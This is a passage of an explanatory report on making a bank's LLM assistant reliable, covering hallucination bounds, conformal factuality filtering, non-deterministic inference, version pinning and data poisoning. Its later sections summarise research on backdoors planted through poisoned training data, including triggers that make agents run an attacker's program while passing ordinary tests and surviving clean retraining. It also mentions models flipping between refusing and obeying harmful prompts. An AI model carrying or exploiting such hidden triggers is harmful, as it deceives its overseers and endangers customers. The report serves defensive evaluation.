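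The proof treats a model as a computable function that learns only from question-answer pairs and must reproduce the one correct answer to every question. The truth can be any computable function, including one built to contradict the models. The proof shows that no model can learn every possible truth, but it does not show that a model must give wrong answers about a bank's fees.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but dispute its practical importance. As with guardrails, errors on infinitely many inputs can still be very rare. For example, infinitely many possible questions are longer than a million characters, but a bank's customers will hardly ever send one. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough good training data and some knowledge of how long inputs tend to be, a suitable training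 method can make the probability of hallucination as small as desired. Their proof assumes nothing about patterns in language or in which answers are true, so the amount of data needed could be enormous.

Abstention is only a partial way around Xu and colleagues' theorem. Although a model can avoid hallucinating by never answering, one that answers any question outside its training data will be wrong for some possible version of the truth. External knowledge is a better way around the theorem, which does not apply to a system that gets facts from a database as well as from training examples. Xu and colleagues consider this approach potentially effective, but say it is an open question whether it will scale to real tasks.

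### The cost of abstaining

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* states that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. Abstaining can greatly reduce errors, but it leaves many questions unanswered. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other entities, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described 38.8% of the entities correctly. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama abstained on about 31% and Gemma on less than 3%. GPT-5 Mini declined 49.7% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49.4%. If the bank's assistant declined half of its million monthly conversations, staff would have to handle 500,000 a month.

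Tests on medical questions show the opposite problem, with models answering when they should abstain. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) reports results on multiple-choice clinical questions with no correct medical answer among the options, so models should have chosen "insufficient information". GPT-4o did so most often, but in only 38.2% of cases, and GPT-5 chose a wrong medical answer in 80.8%. The results show that offering models a way to abstain is not enough to make them do so reliably. Because every question lacked a correct medical answer, these figures are not error rates for ordinary clinical use. Both models are also now over a year old.

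An explicit option to abstain may still help. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), also on medical questions, found that adding this option had more effect on whether models held back unreliable answers than altering the questions did. Models also abstained more often when they were more uncertain. A hospital would have to measure, on its own questions, how often the system answers when it shouldn't and how often it declines when it could have helped.

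The known incidents outside medicine show what a single error can cost, but not how often such errors happen. Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 after submitting legal research with invented cases, and Xu and colleagues cite an airline that was liable for its chatbot's bad advice.

### Conformal factuality

Declining a whole answer because of one doubtful sentence wastes the parts that are correct. Conformal prediction, a method that uses past labelled cases to set a threshold so that the average error rate on similar new cases stays below a chosen level, can remove only the doubtful parts. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced this use of it under the name conformal factuality. A slightly simplified version works as follows:

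1. The bank collects n past questions and generates an answer to each. An LLM splits every answer into separate claims.
2. Software scores each claim, with a higher score for claims that seem more likely to be true. One method generates five more answers to the same question and counts how many contain the claim.
3. People label each claim true or false. For each answer, the bank records the highest score of any false claim, or the lowest possible score if there is none. Deleting all claims up to the recorded score would have left only true ones.
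4. The bank sorts the n recorded scores from lowest to highest. For an error target α, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. For each new answer, the software deletes every claim that scores at or below the threshold. An LLM merges the rest into a reply.

With 99 labelled answers and an error target of 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose this score is 0.72. A new answer states that a transfer to Poland costs £5 (score 0.95), takes one working day (0.80) and has no upper limit (0.40). The software deletes the claim about the limit and keeps the other two.

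This works because the highest score among the new answer's false claims is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when it is ranked with those of the 99 old answers, provided the new answer comes from the same source. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the software deletes every false claim. Mohri and Hashimoto prove that the share of answers with no false claims is at least 90% on average and, if there are no ties, at most 91%.

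Even random scores would give a valid guarantee, though the software would have to delete many more true claims. The labels matter more, because they define what counts as false. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes the score that ranks claims from the reference that determines whether they are correct. The merging step also has to preserve the claims, since an LLM that adds one while rewriting the reply can break the guarantee.

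### What a 90% guarantee covers

The 90% is an average over similar cases. If each of the bank's million monthly conversations contains one answer, up to 100,000 answers a month could still include a false claim. Some groups can fare much worse than others, so the guarantee does not give any particular customer a 90% chance of a correct answer. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes an extension by Cherian and colleagues that provides guarantees across different groups of prompts.

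Even the average guarantee requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the probabilities. A new mix of questions breaks this condition, as it does for ordinary tests, and a new model or a new way of splitting answers can break it too.

The guarantee also averages over random samples of labelled cases. With 99 cases and no ties, the bank has about a 46% chance of getting a threshold whose true failure rate is above 10%. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split 50 cases into halves for calibration and testing, the measured share of correct answers had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. A bank that wants 95% confidence that its own threshold keeps the failure rate to 10% or less can use the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th, which means deleting more claims.

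Stricter error targets require more labelled cases. A target of 0.1% requires at least 999. With exactly 999, the threshold is the highest recorded score, so a single confident falsehood among the labelled answers could make the software delete nearly everything.

An empty reply counts as correct because it contains no false claims. If half of all replies are empty and 10% of all replies contain a false claim, the error rate among non-empty replies is 20%. Omissions don't count as errors either. If the software deletes a true sentence about a late-payment charge, the remaining answer may mislead the customer even though every claim in it is true.

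### How much content the filter deletes

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, with 50 questions from each of three datasets. For short biographies, filtering raised the share of answers without a false claim from about 25% to 80%, but deleted around half of all claims. It removed a journalist's date of birth and a claim about award nominations from one biography. On questions people had typed into Google, deleting about a quarter of the claims raised the share of answers without a false claim by around 15 percentage points. On mathematics problems, deleting about a tenth gave a similar improvement.

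Replies become less useful as the target gets stricter. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested the filter with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. At strict targets, many replies were empty or contained too little information to be useful. The tests were easier than real use in one respect, because the model always received a reference text that was sufficient to answer the question, whereas a bank's search software will sometimes find the wrong page.

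Chen and colleagues also deliberately broke the exchangeability condition. When they set the threshold using claims from GPT-4 and applied it to answers from Qwen3 4B, a small open model, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. In another test, they replaced some true claims with plausible falsehoods, and factuality dropped sharply. Setting the threshold on data with a similar proportion of falsehoods brought factuality back to the target but left many more replies empty. The bank would have to know that proportion in advance, since a threshold set on data with too few falsehoods still missed the target.

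Better scoring can preserve more of the answer. Chen and colleagues found that small entailment models scored claims at least as well as LLMs. They report that the small models used over 100 times less computation, though their own table implies about 30 times less for one of the LLMs. Larger LLMs did not reliably score claims better than smaller ones.

Other work changes how the system produces or selects claims. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses the problem that deleting one step in a chain of reasoning can leave later steps without a basis. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) steers the model towards answers whose claims score well, instead of deleting claims afterwards, and allows it to abstain. It reports much more useful answers at the desired level of factuality, especially when claims depend on each other. Its proof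 shows that the estimated risk approaches the true risk as the number of labelled cases grows, so a bank with only 99 cases should ask how large the remaining error could be.

Two recent papers cover systems that search several times before answering. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that stricter targets can leave fewer claims in the reply, or none, for these systems too. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026), an agent decides what to look up, and the evidence it finds determines the claims' scores. A bank that changes how its agent searches should therefore set the threshold again using new cases.

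### Checking answers against documents and rules

A bank with a trusted record to check against can avoid much of this deletion. The methods below differ in how much of the checking ordinary software can do exactly.

| Method | What software can check exactly | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval alone | Which documents the model received | The model can contradict or ignore them |
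| Retrieval with citation checks | That a cited document exists and contains the quoted words | The passage may not support the claim |
| Answers drawn from approved text | That every displayed passage is in the approved collection | The passage may not answer the question |
| Logic-based checks | That the values in an answer satisfy the written rules | The values or the coded rules may be wrong |

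Retrieval greatly improves accuracy. In Chen and colleagues' test on biographies of little-known people, Qwen3 4B performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 when all three had the same reference text. But retrieval does not bound the error rate, because a model can still misread the text or add to it.

Citation checks catch some of these errors. Checking that each cited document exists would have caught the lawyers' invented cases. It is harder to determine whether a passage supports a claim, and an entailment model's result can depend on how much of the document it is given at once. Chen and colleagues compared each claim with the whole document and with each sentence separately. Under their most cautious rule, a claim passed only if at least one sentence supported it and none contradicted it. The bank has to measure how often such a checker passes unsupported claims, as it would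 for any other judge.

Displaying approved text word for word, as in the action selector pattern, removes the need for an entailment model and prevents the LLM from inventing a fee. The LLM can still select the fee for the wrong type of account. This method suits questions the bank can anticipate, and the assistant has to decline other questions or pass them to staff.

Logic-based checks can handle answers that depend on a customer's circumstances. Suppose the bank waives its overdraft fee for students whose overdraft is no more than £500. The assistant tells a student with a £650 overdraft that she will pay no fee. Software turns the answer into three values (student: yes, overdraft: £650, fee waived: yes), compares them with the rule and blocks the answer. The check is exact for those values, but if an LLM extracts them and misreads £650 as £500, the wrong answer passes. The bank can reduce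 this risk by taking the overdraft from its account records instead of the conversation.

Checking one customer's values against a rule like this takes very little computation. General statements, such as "no student ever pays more than £20 in fees", can be much harder to check because the software has to consider every possible case. An exact procedure can check statements about adding and comparing whole numbers, but Xu and colleagues note that its running time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the statement. The exact guards that Amer and colleagues describe are therefore most practical for narrow rules with known inputs.

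Suppose the assistant answers questions about fees only by displaying entries from the price list. If the bank checked a random sample of 2,995 of these conversations and found no errors, its guarantee might read: "Every fee the assistant displays is an entry in the current price list. With 95% confidence, no more than 0.1% of conversations about fees show the wrong entry."

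## Non-determinism and changes to the model

Two customers who ask the bank's assistant the same question can get different answers because the software draws tokens at random, rounding in the model's arithmetic depends on how the server groups requests, and people change the model, its prompt or the documents it reads. Engineers can remove the variation from random draws and rounding, but they can't keep a live service unchanged forever, so the bank also has to detect each change and decide which of its test results still apply.

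### Why temperature zero is not enough

At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. The same question should then produce the same answer every time. In practice it often doesn't, because computers round numbers and the result can depend on the order of the calculation:

(10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1

10¹⁶ + (−10¹⁶ + 1) = 0

Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, too few to distinguish −10¹⁶ + 1 from −10¹⁶, so the 1 disappears if the computer adds it to the large number first. LLMs generally use shorter number formats, which lose small terms much sooner.

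*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports that the order of addition changes with the load on the server. Servers process several customers' requests together as a batch, and each request involves long sums. A large batch gives every processor core whole sums to work through, but a small one would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum between several cores and then add up the partial results. This can change the rounding even though the numbers being added are the same.

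An LLM server would repeat its answers if it received exactly the same requests in the same batches, but no customer controls what the others send, so the same request can get different answers. Thinking Machines Lab argues that when a typical LLM generates text, this variation does not come from processor cores finishing in an unpredictable order, which is the cause engineers often give. A graphics processor (GPU) that repeats one matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets identical results each time.

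The researchers gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All the answers began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When two tokens have nearly equal probabilities, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then builds on that choice.

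Both birthplaces are correct, but the probabilities of "is" and "is not" could be just as close in a sentence about whether a customer is liable for a fee.

### Making answers repeatable

Batch-invariant software adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When a model refers back to 1,000 earlier tokens, for example, the software always splits the sum into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, instead of choosing the number of pieces to suit the load. With this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

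Making an LLM's outputs repeatable slows it down. In a separate test on a much smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 seconds with a first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after one improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, a program that runs LLMs on servers, though the workload was different. In one test, SGLang's normal mode produced 18 different outputs in 50 trials, while its deterministic mode produced only one distinct output in every test. Because of the slowdown, LMSYS recommended deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

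Operators can now switch on a deterministic mode in the serving programs SGLang and vLLM. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* explains how to make random sampling repeatable. The software computes its random draws from a number called a seed, so the same input and seed give the same answer even above temperature zero. A bank can therefore keep the variety of random sampling and still reproduce any answer, as long as it records the seed.

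vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes that program's option as a beta version that may reduce speed. It lists dozens of tested models and supports certain GPUs from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel, whereas vLLM previously required NVIDIA's H or B series. Some models that run across several GPUs can still give varying results, although none of the tested models has this problem. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) mentions later work on getting identical results when engineers divide a model between GPUs in different ways.

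A bank should still test batch invariance on its own hardware. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`* describes a vLLM test in which two ways of running a model should have given the same output. With batch invariance switched on, the test failed intermittently on NVIDIA's L4 GPUs but passed on other hardware.

Banks that rent a model through a supplier's service may not have that option, and may not have a temperature setting either. OpenRouter, which relays requests to many companies' models, notes that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer has sampling parameters, which include temperature. Even where the setting exists, software may alter the bank's request before it reaches the model. Agno's *Honor temperature 0 on Claude for deterministic output* describes a bug in Agno's software for building AI agents. The software dropped a temperature of zero before sending the request, so Claude ran at its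 default of about 1.0.

### Repeated tests of the same prompt

Repeated tests show how much a model's behaviour varies in practice. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, April 2026) reports the results of giving Gemma 3N E4B, a small Google model, each safety prompt in a set 100 times at each of three temperatures. An LLM judge counted every answer as a failure unless it was safe and coherent. The failure rate was about 5.5% at temperature zero, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0.

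Temperature has a small effect here, and raising it can lower the failure rate. Broadwater's *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives a fuller account of a second experiment, which used 90 prompts from 18 risk categories on four models. The failure rate of OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B fell from about 8% at temperature zero to about 3% at 0.8. Gemma failed on 19.5% of its 9,000 answers at temperature zero, far more than on the first set of prompts at any temperature, so the choice of prompts affected its failure rate much more than temperature did.

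The definition of failure also had a large effect. The judge failed answers that avoided a harmful request without explicitly refusing it, and these made up most of Gemma's failures, while most of GPT-OSS's were gibberish. Only 5.4% of Gemma's answers were actually harmful, compared with 1.3% of GPT-OSS's.

For all four models, fewer prompts were free of failures after many runs than after three, as one would expect if some failures are intermittent. Broadwater also cites work by Larsen in which models switched between refusing and obeying the same harmful prompt when the seed or temperature changed.

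The overall failure rates are weaker evidence of non-determinism, because they include prompts that fail every time. A rate of 5.5% could mean that 5.5% of prompts always fail, or that every prompt fails 5.5% of the time. One run per prompt gives the right rate on average across many prompts, contrary to Broadwater's claim that tests with only a few runs systematically underestimate it. But a single run per prompt can't show which prompts fail intermittently.

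Gemma's published score was 0.978 on a scale from 0 to 1 with three runs per prompt, but the labels from 100 runs imply a score of about 0.88. Extra runs alone would not produce such a large drop, so the gap needs another explanation. Both papers are by one independent researcher and report the same first experiment, so they amount to a single study that nobody else has yet confirmed.

### How many repeats a test needs

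The case for repeating prompts doesn't depend on that study. If the assistant gets a question wrong 5% of the time, independently on each run, the chance that three runs all succeed is

0.95³ ≈ 0.86

Three runs therefore miss the problem about 86% of the time. The bank needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. For an outcome as rare as "New York City" in the Feynman test, which appeared in 0.8% of answers, it would need 373 runs.

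Single runs can also make a useless repair look successful. Suppose that each of 1,000 test questions fails 5% of the time. A single run will produce about 50 failures. If the bank edits the system prompt and repeats only those 50 questions, about 47 or 48 will pass even if the edit changed nothing. The other 950 questions are just as likely to fail, but the test report lists them as passes.

Repeating questions leaves less time for different ones. With 3,000 test conversations, the bank could ask 3,000 questions once each or 50 questions 60 times each. The wider test gives a better estimate of the average failure rate in real use, while the repeated test shows whether particular answers are stable. It makes sense to run the wider test first and then repeat the questions where inconsistent answers would do the most harm, such as those about overdraft charges or reporting fraud.

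To find inconsistencies, the bank could compare the fee, date or yes-or-no decision in each answer instead of the wording. If a yes-or-no answer is wrong 5% of the time at random, two customers in identical circumstances have a 9.5% chance of receiving opposite answers.

Repeated tests also need a realistic server load. On an otherwise idle test server, the batch size may never change, so 60 runs at temperature zero could all give the same answer. On the live server, the batch size varies, and customers may see answers that the testers never saw.

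### The benefits and limits of repeatability

If a customer complains that the assistant promised her a free overdraft, the conversation log shows whether it did. If the system is repeatable, the bank can also investigate why. It can rerun the conversation without one of the retrieved documents, and if the promise disappears, that document contributed to it. If the system's answers vary at random, the promise might have disappeared anyway. Repeatability also allows an auditor to rerun logged conversations and confirm that the system the bank describes produced those answers.

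Repeatability makes regression tests, which check whether a change has broken something that used to work, much less laborious. If the bank moves to new servers and reruns 3,000 logged conversations, people need to review only the answers that differ. Without repeatability, the bank has to compare failure rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it would need to judge about 1,800 conversations on the old system and another 1,800 on the new one.

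A deterministic assistant can still be wrong every time. If it gets the overdraft rule wrong, all 10,000 students who send the same question in the same context get the same wrong answer. This error is easier to find and reproduce than one that affects 5% of them at random, but it does more damage until someone finds it.

The promise of identical answers also applies only to identical inputs. A customer who adds "please" or misspells "overdraft" has sent a new input, and the model may answer it differently. To treat customers consistently regardless of how they phrase a question, the bank can have ordinary software apply the overdraft rule to their account records. The bank still has to test whether the assistant handles the different phrasings as the same question.

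Attackers also benefit from determinism. If every request uses the same seed, an injection that works once will work whenever the attacker can recreate the same input. Resending a failed attack unchanged will not work, but the attacker can still reword it.

### Keeping earlier evidence valid

Version pinning keeps earlier test results valid by fixing each component to a named version until the bank decides to change it. For models, using a dated name can be enough. The date in Anthropic's "claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929", for instance, identifies one release.

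A dated model name doesn't identify everything that can affect the output. Zhang, Ding and colleagues point out that the type and number of GPUs and the serving software can all change the order of calculations. A bank that runs its own model can keep these fixed. It should also fix the system prompt, guardrails and sampling settings, and keep a dated copy of each version of the document store. A bank that rents a model has to ask the supplier which of these components can change without notice.

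For every conversation, the bank needs to log the full input, including retrieved passages and the results of any tool calls, as well as the answer, the component versions and the seed, so that it can trace each answer to the version that produced it. The log should contain the settings that the software actually sent, because a record of the intended settings would not have revealed Agno's bug.

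Pinning everything indefinitely would do harm, since an assistant with last year's price list quotes last year's fees. The bank can instead decide in advance which changes trigger which tests. Broadwater suggests running repeated-prompt tests whenever an organisation deploys or updates a model. A fuller set of triggers for the bank might look like this:

| Change | Effect on earlier evidence | New test |
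|---|---|---|
| Model version, system prompt, guardrail or sampling settings | Any answer may change | A full random sample, plus repeated runs of critical questions |
| Price list or another document | Answers that use the new text may be wrong, and searches may find different passages | Questions about the changed entries, plus a check that other searches still work |
| GPU type, number of GPUs or serving software | Rounding may change close choices between tokens | A rerun of logged conversations, with review of answers that differ |
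| Customers or their questions | The old sample no longer matches real use | A new random sample of conversations |

The table assumes that the bank can rerun conversations exactly. If it can't, a change of GPU or serving software also calls for a full random sample.

Some upgrades force customers to change their settings. Claude Sonnet 3.7 accepted both temperature and top_p (which limits random draws to the most likely tokens). Anthropic warned customers moving to Sonnet 4.5 that they could set only one. It announced the same restriction for Claude Opus 4.1 in its *Release Notes* in August 2025. A bank that had tested its assistant with both settings would have had to choose and test a new configuration.

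Suppliers' documentation helps with planning such a move. Anthropic's *Migration guides* covers the change to its latest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and refers readers to release notes for updates to the service. The bank also needs a contract that requires the supplier to give notice before changing or withdrawing the version the bank uses, and to keep the old and new versions available together for a period. During that period, the bank can send copies of customers' questions to the new version and judge the answers without showing them to customers.

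The notice period has to be long enough for the bank to test the new version. The 250 hours of review needed to support a 0.1% limit would take five full-time reviewers about a week and a half. If the new version fails, the bank needs time to correct the problem and test again on fresh conversations. If the supplier withdraws the old version before then, the bank has to either run an assistant it hasn't finished testing or switch it off.

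## Data poisoning and the limits of inspection

Pinning a model to one version stops it changing, but that version may already contain behaviour that an attacker planted by poisoning its training data. A bank that rents a model sees none of this data, and even the developer has too much of it to read.

### Where corrupted data can enter

Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, argue that "poisoning" is too vague a term by itself, because the defence depends on which data the attacker can reach. For the bank's assistant, the main entry points are these:

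| Entry point | Who can supply data | Who decides what gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data, from which the model first learns language and facts | Anyone who publishes on the web | The model's developer |
| Fine-tuning data, the examples used in further training | The developer's staff and contractors, or the bank's | Whoever runs the fine-tuning |
| Feedback, such as ratings of answers | Paid raters and sometimes users | Whoever trains on the ratings |
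| Model files | Anyone who can alter them before use | The developer, the download site and whoever runs the model |
| Retrieval store, the documents the assistant searches | Bank staff and outside sources the bank imports | The bank |

A bank can give outsiders access without meaning to. If it trains a model on customers' ratings, any customer can influence the training. If the assistant saves notes from conversations and consults them later, any customer can write to the assistant's document store.

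### Poisoning a topic

Some poisoning makes a model worse for everyone who asks about a subject. Alber and colleagues simulated such an attack by planting false medical information in the Pile, a widely used collection of training text. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) summarizes their *Nature Medicine* study in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025).

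Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation from 2,000 AI-written articles. Harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%, which does not mean that 4.8% of its answers were harmful. The experiment did not involve patients.

NYU Langone, the medical centre where the research took place, reports that popular public benchmarks failed to detect the poisoned models. The researchers found the damage by testing for harmful medical content, and a hospital could do the same by testing the subjects its patients ask about. The team also built a filter that compares a model's output with a database of established relationships between medical concepts. In a simulation, the filter caught 91.9% of malicious content, so about 8% got through.

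### Backdoors from a few hundred documents

A backdoor is harder to find, because a bank assistant with one could answer every test question correctly and reveal account details only to someone who types the attacker's trigger phrase.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) examined how much data such an attack needs. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, so larger models got proportionally more data, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each training set, and trained each combination of model size,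 data amount and number of poisoned documents three times.

The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. To measure this, the researchers had each model continue 300 texts with and without the phrase and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity is higher for more random text, and an increase of more than 50 meant the text had visibly broken down.

One hundred poisoned documents did not reliably create the backdoor in any model. With 250, the backdoor worked at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models much harder to poison.

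Anthropic's chart for 250 poisoned documents shows perplexity rising by about 240 in the smallest model and by 400 to 500 in the two largest. Diluting the poison with more clean data therefore gave no visible protection.

The team found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

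Producing gibberish is much less serious than leaking data. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also points out that attackers' main difficulty is getting their pages into a developer's training set, which the researchers assumed they could do. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives realistic alignment training. In a separate experiment, where a trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

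### Backdoors that survive later training

A year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor with a more harmful behaviour would survive later training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run the attacker's program.

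The researchers gave each agent about 1,000 prompts containing the trigger, with 32 attempts at each, and counted an attack as successful if any attempt produced the malicious command. When the trigger was text that could occur naturally in the victim's own requests, attacks succeeded on 13.1% of prompts for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. When the trigger was a rare string that the attacker had to place in something the agent read, the largest model's rate was 10.5%. The rates per attempt are lower, but 92.7% over 32 attempts implies an average of at least about 8% per attempt.

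The backdoor was almost invisible without the trigger. The agents never produced the malicious command on a standard set of command-line tasks, and they produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts when the trigger was removed from the test prompts. After pre-training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

These results do not show that 250 documents are enough to plant a harmful action. The 0.1% rate corresponds to about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, the rare trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. All three model sizes also used the same amount of training data, so the experiment did not test whether the number of documents needed stays constant as training sets grow. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable because success rose with model size, but nobody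 has demonstrated this attack on a model that large.

Later training removes some backdoors. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the refusal examples used in fine-tuning, or about 90 examples, produced a backdoor that worked on over 90% of prompts with the trigger. Further training on clean preference data deactivated it. The same kind of training barely weakened the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' largest model, where the success rate fell from 92.0% to 91.3%. The two experiments planted different behaviours at different stages, which may explain why the results differ. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that retraining on trusted data does not always help. A bank therefore cannot conclude that a model is clean just because its developer trained it further on clean data.

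### Why ordinary tests give no bound

Suppose a share q of the assistant's conversations contain the trigger. Its failure rate is then

failure rate = (1 − q) · p₀ + q · p₁

where p₀ is the failure rate without the trigger and p₁ the rate with it. If none of the bank's 2,995 test conversations contains the trigger, a clean result limits p₀ to 0.1% but leaves p₁ anywhere between zero and 100%. However small q is, an attacker who knows the trigger succeeds at the rate p₁, not at the average rate.

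Guessing the trigger is rarely practical. There are about 141 trillion strings of ten lowercase letters, and trying each one once would take almost 4,500 years at 1,000 tests a second. Guesses that come close to the trigger may not help either, since similar phrases seldom set off the backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

Triggers made of ordinary text are easier to find, provided the tests resemble the victim's real work. Hu and colleagues used a company's name in a file path as a natural trigger, and it also worked for paths that did not appear in the poisoned data. A bank should therefore test with its own name, file paths and document formats, which a public benchmark will not contain. If these tests find nothing, other triggers may still exist.

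Inspecting the training data also has to be extremely thorough. If a filter catches 99% of poisoned documents, an attacker who gets 25,000 of them into the collection still has 250 left. Hu and colleagues found that poisoned documents can read like ordinary prose, which gives a filter little to detect. Anthropic mentions that the developer does have one advantage, because the attacker has to choose the documents first and the developer can then examine both the data and the finished model with methods the attacker did not anticipate.

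### A majority vote that gives a bound

For classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers, training can limit what poisoned data can do even if nobody finds it. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training data between many classifiers and let them vote:

1. A fixed formula assigns each training example to one of k groups, using only the content of that example.
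2. The developer trains a separate classifier on each group.
3. Every classifier votes on each new input, and the answer with the most votes wins. If there is a tie, the answer with the lower number in a fixed list wins.

Adding or removing one training example changes only one group, so it can change at most one vote.

Suppose the bank trains 1,000 classifiers to recognise messages that report fraud. "Fraud" is answer 0 and "not fraud" is answer 1. For one message, the vote is 620 to 380 in favour of fraud. Each vote that an attacker switches reduces this lead of 240 by two. After 120 switches the vote is tied at 500 each, and "fraud" still wins because it has the lower number. The decision therefore tolerates 120 poisoned examples, and a 121st could reverse it. If "fraud" had the higher number, it would lose the tie and tolerate only 119. In general,

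tolerance = (winner's votes − rival's votes − t) / 2, rounded down

where t is 0 if the winner would also win a tie and 1 if it would not. With more than two possible answers, the tolerance is the lowest value for any rival.

A poisoned example here means one the attacker has added or removed. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes the original and adds a new version that may belong to another group. The bank's decision therefore tolerates 60 altered examples.

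The result needs no confidence level, and the bank does not have to know which examples are poisoned. If an attacker added up to 120 of the bank's training examples, classifiers trained without them would have reached the same decision on this message. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the protection extends to backdoors, assuming that the trigger does not work without poisoned training data. The bank counts the votes on the message as it arrives, including any trigger. The decision can still be wrong, because 620 classifiers trained on clean data can all be wrong.

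Training also has to be repeatable, because otherwise a classifier's vote could change even if its training data did not. Levine and Feizi make it repeatable by sorting the examples and fixing the random seeds.

The method's main drawback is that each classifier learns from a small part of the data, which matters more for harder tasks. On handwritten digits, at least half of the test images were still classified correctly after more than 500 training images were added or removed. On traffic signs the figure was 20, and on small colour photographs it was nine. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) relies on a conjecture to argue that no defence can do much better than this approach when the approach uses the most data-efficient learning method available.

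### Why the vote does not carry over to LLMs

Dividing up the training data would leave each model too small to do the assistant's job. The largest model in the 250-document experiment was trained on 260 billion tokens. If a developer split these between 1,000 models, each would get 260 million, enough for a model with 13 million parameters at the same ratio of data to size. Even with this split, 250 poisoned documents could switch the votes of 250 models, more than twice the number needed to overturn a 620–380 decision.

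Free text is also hard to vote on. A thousand models might answer a question about overdrafts in a thousand different wordings, so no answer would have a majority. The models could vote on one token at a time, but Ghitu and Wicker (2026) explain in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* that each guarantee then assumes the earlier tokens are unchanged. If poison changes the third token, the models are continuing a different sentence and the guarantees for later tokens no longer apply. The guarantee for a whole passage therefore covers only as much poisoning as its weakest token can tolerate.

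Ghitu and Wicker's partial solution is to certify that poisoning cannot produce a particular harmful output, rather than that no word will change. They tested it on a one-billion-parameter model that chooses which software tool to call. They divided 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 groups and trained a version of the model on each group. In the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to cause a different valid tool call.

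This guarantee is real, but it requires much more computation. Running the 500 versions on a single GPU took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for the original model. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but require far more hardware. Even without an attack, the system picked the right tool in only 67% of cases.

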